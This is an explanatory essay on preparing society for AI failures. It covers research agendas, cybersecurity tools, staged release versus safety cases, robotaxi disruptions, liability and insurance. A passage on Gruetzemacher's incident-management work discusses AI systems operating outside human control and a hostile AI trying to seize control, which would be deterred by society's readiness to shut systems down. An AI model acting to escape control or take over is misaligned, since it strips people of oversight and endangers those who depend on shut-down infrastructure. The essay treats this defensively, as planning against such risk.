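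Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. The first edition's three pillars were assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The second edition added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. The contributors expect AI to cause some incidents "even when safeguards are in place". They note that resilience improves with practice but society gets few chances to practise, so they want researchers to learn as much as possible from today's smaller harms.

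Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely on resilience more heavily. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither records of past cases, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do. Policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies would also create single points of failure, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it.

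They sort their own measures into four groups. Three should help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on risks
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes releasing models for anyone to download, and might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course offers limited protection after a release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

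*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, but it says the policy conclusions may be correct. People who disagree about the future of AI can therefore agree on early warning systems and incident reporting, but they have good reason to disagree about open release.

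### Money, tools and results

Bengio and colleagues list the money committed to resilience by early 2026. OpenAI had promised $50 million for causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic had promised $10 million for research on economic effects. Britain's AI Security Institute had offered up to £4 million in small grants, and a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI held $2 million. These commitments total about $67 million, or 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The total excludes the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion, which also covers other causes. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much of that pledge is for resilience.

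The best-developed tools are in cybersecurity. Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws automatically. DARPA reported in August 2025 that the finalists' systems had found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real ones.

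Those results measure how tools performed in a contest and don't show that any country has become safer. Attackers can use similar tools. The Singapore contributors note that new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can repair them before someone exploits them, and a small hospital may take months to install an update.

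Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most other measures, including media literacy courses and tools that detect AI-made images, work against AI risks. This is partly because the benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for the measures or test them. Governments have also been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that "getting our policy act together is hard".

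### When shutting down AI does harm

The last step in most emergency plans for AI is to switch the system off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly. The responses range from isolating a single system to shutting down data centres, networks and even electricity supplies. The most drastic responses could kill people who depend on medical equipment and interrupt supplies of food and medicine.

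Gruetzemacher proposes "resilience to containment measures", which means preparing society for the shutdown as well as for the AI failure. Officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. Gruetzemacher also suggests, much more speculatively, that such preparation would deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary failures. Suppose hospitals and banks across a country use one model, and engineers suspect a fault that would do $1 billion of harm if it is real. If switching the model off costs $200 million in cancelled operations and late payments, it is worthwhile only if the fault is at least 20% likely. If every user has a practised fallback and the shutdown costs only $20 million, the threshold falls to 2%. Early warnings are rarely certain, so whether they are worth acting on depends largely on the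 cost of a shutdown.

Some failures involve no hostile AI system, such as those that occur when automated systems interact too fast for people to follow. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers can reset quickly, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. Someone still has to remove the cause before restarting the systems, or the failure will begin again.

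The order in which services are restored also matters, because a restored service may be of limited use while others it depends on are still down. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because roads and railways were disrupted and airline staff couldn't get to work. A hospital would have a similar problem if it restored its AI triage assistant before its patient records.

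### Release first or prove first

OpenAI argues that gradual release builds resilience. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI and adapt to it. It had been more cautious in 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that such caution would suit a world in which very powerful AI arrives in one leap. It now expects continuous improvement, and so sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly supports this view, since ordinary use quickly exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed.

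*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make a safety case before deploying a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer could argue, for example, that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop the model if it tried.

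In a safety case, a robotaxi company might claim that none of its cars will block a junction for more than two minutes in a blackout. It would argue that the cars can cross junctions unaided when the traffic lights are out and that remote staff can handle the remaining requests for help, citing the results of a drill. Critics can then challenge each step, perhaps by pointing out that the drill used 50 cars when the fleet has 1,000.

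Safety cases can also make people overconfident. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of service. An AI developer with years of successful releases could easily make the same mistake.

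San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants robotaxi companies to demonstrate through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote to California's transportation secretary in July 2026, in a letter quoted by EV Wire. He also wants the companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adjust their service during emergencies and share live data with the city, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo disruptions*. He has little power to require any of this, because the state regulates the cars.

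KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches. Those successes are relevant evidence, but a few of them prove little. An inspector would need to see 29 comparable events in a row go well to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten would go badly. No city has that many blackouts, so most of the evidence would have to come from exercises.

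Lurie's demand is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. They oppose "extraordinary" interventions. As summarised by Stephen Downes, an education writer who disagrees with them, such interventions tend to restrict activity because of harm that hasn't happened yet, limit people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal process of government. Lurie was responding to stoppages that had already happened and asked the usual state authorities to act, though his rules would also apply to companies whose cars had never stalled.

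The wider dispute depends partly on whether early failures are small and reversible. A staged rollout limits harm that grows with the number of users and that the company can undo. It offers much less protection against a sexualised image that strangers have copied, and none once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download. The Singapore contributors estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable private ones. When a new danger appears in a private model, society may therefore have less than a year to adapt before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

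Gradual release also depends on lessons carrying over to newer systems. A test for flattery can be run on every later model, and a nurse who has learnt to question one assistant's advice will probably question the next one's. But experience with a chatbot that only answers questions is a poor guide to an agent that can log in to other companies' computers. OpenAI said in 2023 that the downsides of continuous deployment could come to outweigh the benefits, and that it would then change its plans significantly.

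When a company learns from its AI system's failures, the people harmed by those failures are often not the ones who benefit. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union in San Francisco, told KQED that if the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". The company gets data that improve its product, but the firefighters stuck behind the cars never agreed to the risk, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, whom researchers also watch closely.

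Gradual release can be combined with requiring proof in advance. The Singapore contributors suggest studying AI's effects on mental health through a cautious rollout modelled on clinical trials, in which each stage must produce evidence before the next begins. It makes sense to demand the most proof in advance where a failure would be irreversible or affect many people at once, and to rely more on gradual release for faults that appear only in everyday use.

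### Who pays for resilience

If the public prepares for AI failures, developers may have less reason to prevent them. For example, a developer that must fully compensate victims would spend $10 million on a safeguard that prevents $30 million of harm. But if the government has already spent $15 million on defences that reduce the harm to $8 million, it is cheaper for the developer to pay compensation. The total cost then rises from $10 million to $23 million, and taxpayers bear most of it.

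Supporters of resilience can reply that safeguards will sometimes fail no matter who is responsible. If an AI failure delays an ambulance, the patient needs help long before a court decides who should pay. If a criminal has altered a downloaded model, there may be no company to sue. A country also gains from its own preparations. RAND, an American research institute, argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

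This reply shows that the public should prepare, but leaves open who should pay. Only a hospital can drill its nurses in sorting patients without the triage assistant, but its contract could require the vendor to pay for the drills. Governments could likewise charge developers for the defences that their products make necessary, which would restore developers' incentive to build the safeguard in the earlier example.

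Liability makes companies pay for harm after it has happened. Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness injured them. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, includes software and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Victims still have to link the defect to their injury, though the law makes this easier in complex cases. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that uncertainty about causes limits what liability can do for AI, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

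Lawsuits also work badly for harms that are very small or very large. A thousand drivers who each lose 20 minutes behind a stalled robotaxi will not sue, although together they lose more than 300 hours. A fee for each minute that a car blocks a lane would make its operator pay for some of that delay without a trial. Hatlestad proposes a related fee on miles that robotaxis drive empty. At the other extreme, a company worth $5 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

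Compulsory insurance could provide money for victims and reward careful companies with lower premiums. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and few exist for AI. They also rely on claims not all arriving at once. If 200 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, and their failures are independent, the insurer expects two claims a year and will almost never face more than eight. If all 200 use the same model and one fault would affect them all, the average cost is still $2 million a year, but the insurer must be ready to pay $200 million at once. This risk may explain some insurers' caution. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

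AI developers could jointly cover losses too large for one insurer, as American nuclear plant operators do. Each operator has to buy private insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. The scheme provides about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. However, the law also caps the nuclear operators' liability at the amount the scheme provides. An AI fund with such a cap would leave the public to pay for any losses above it.
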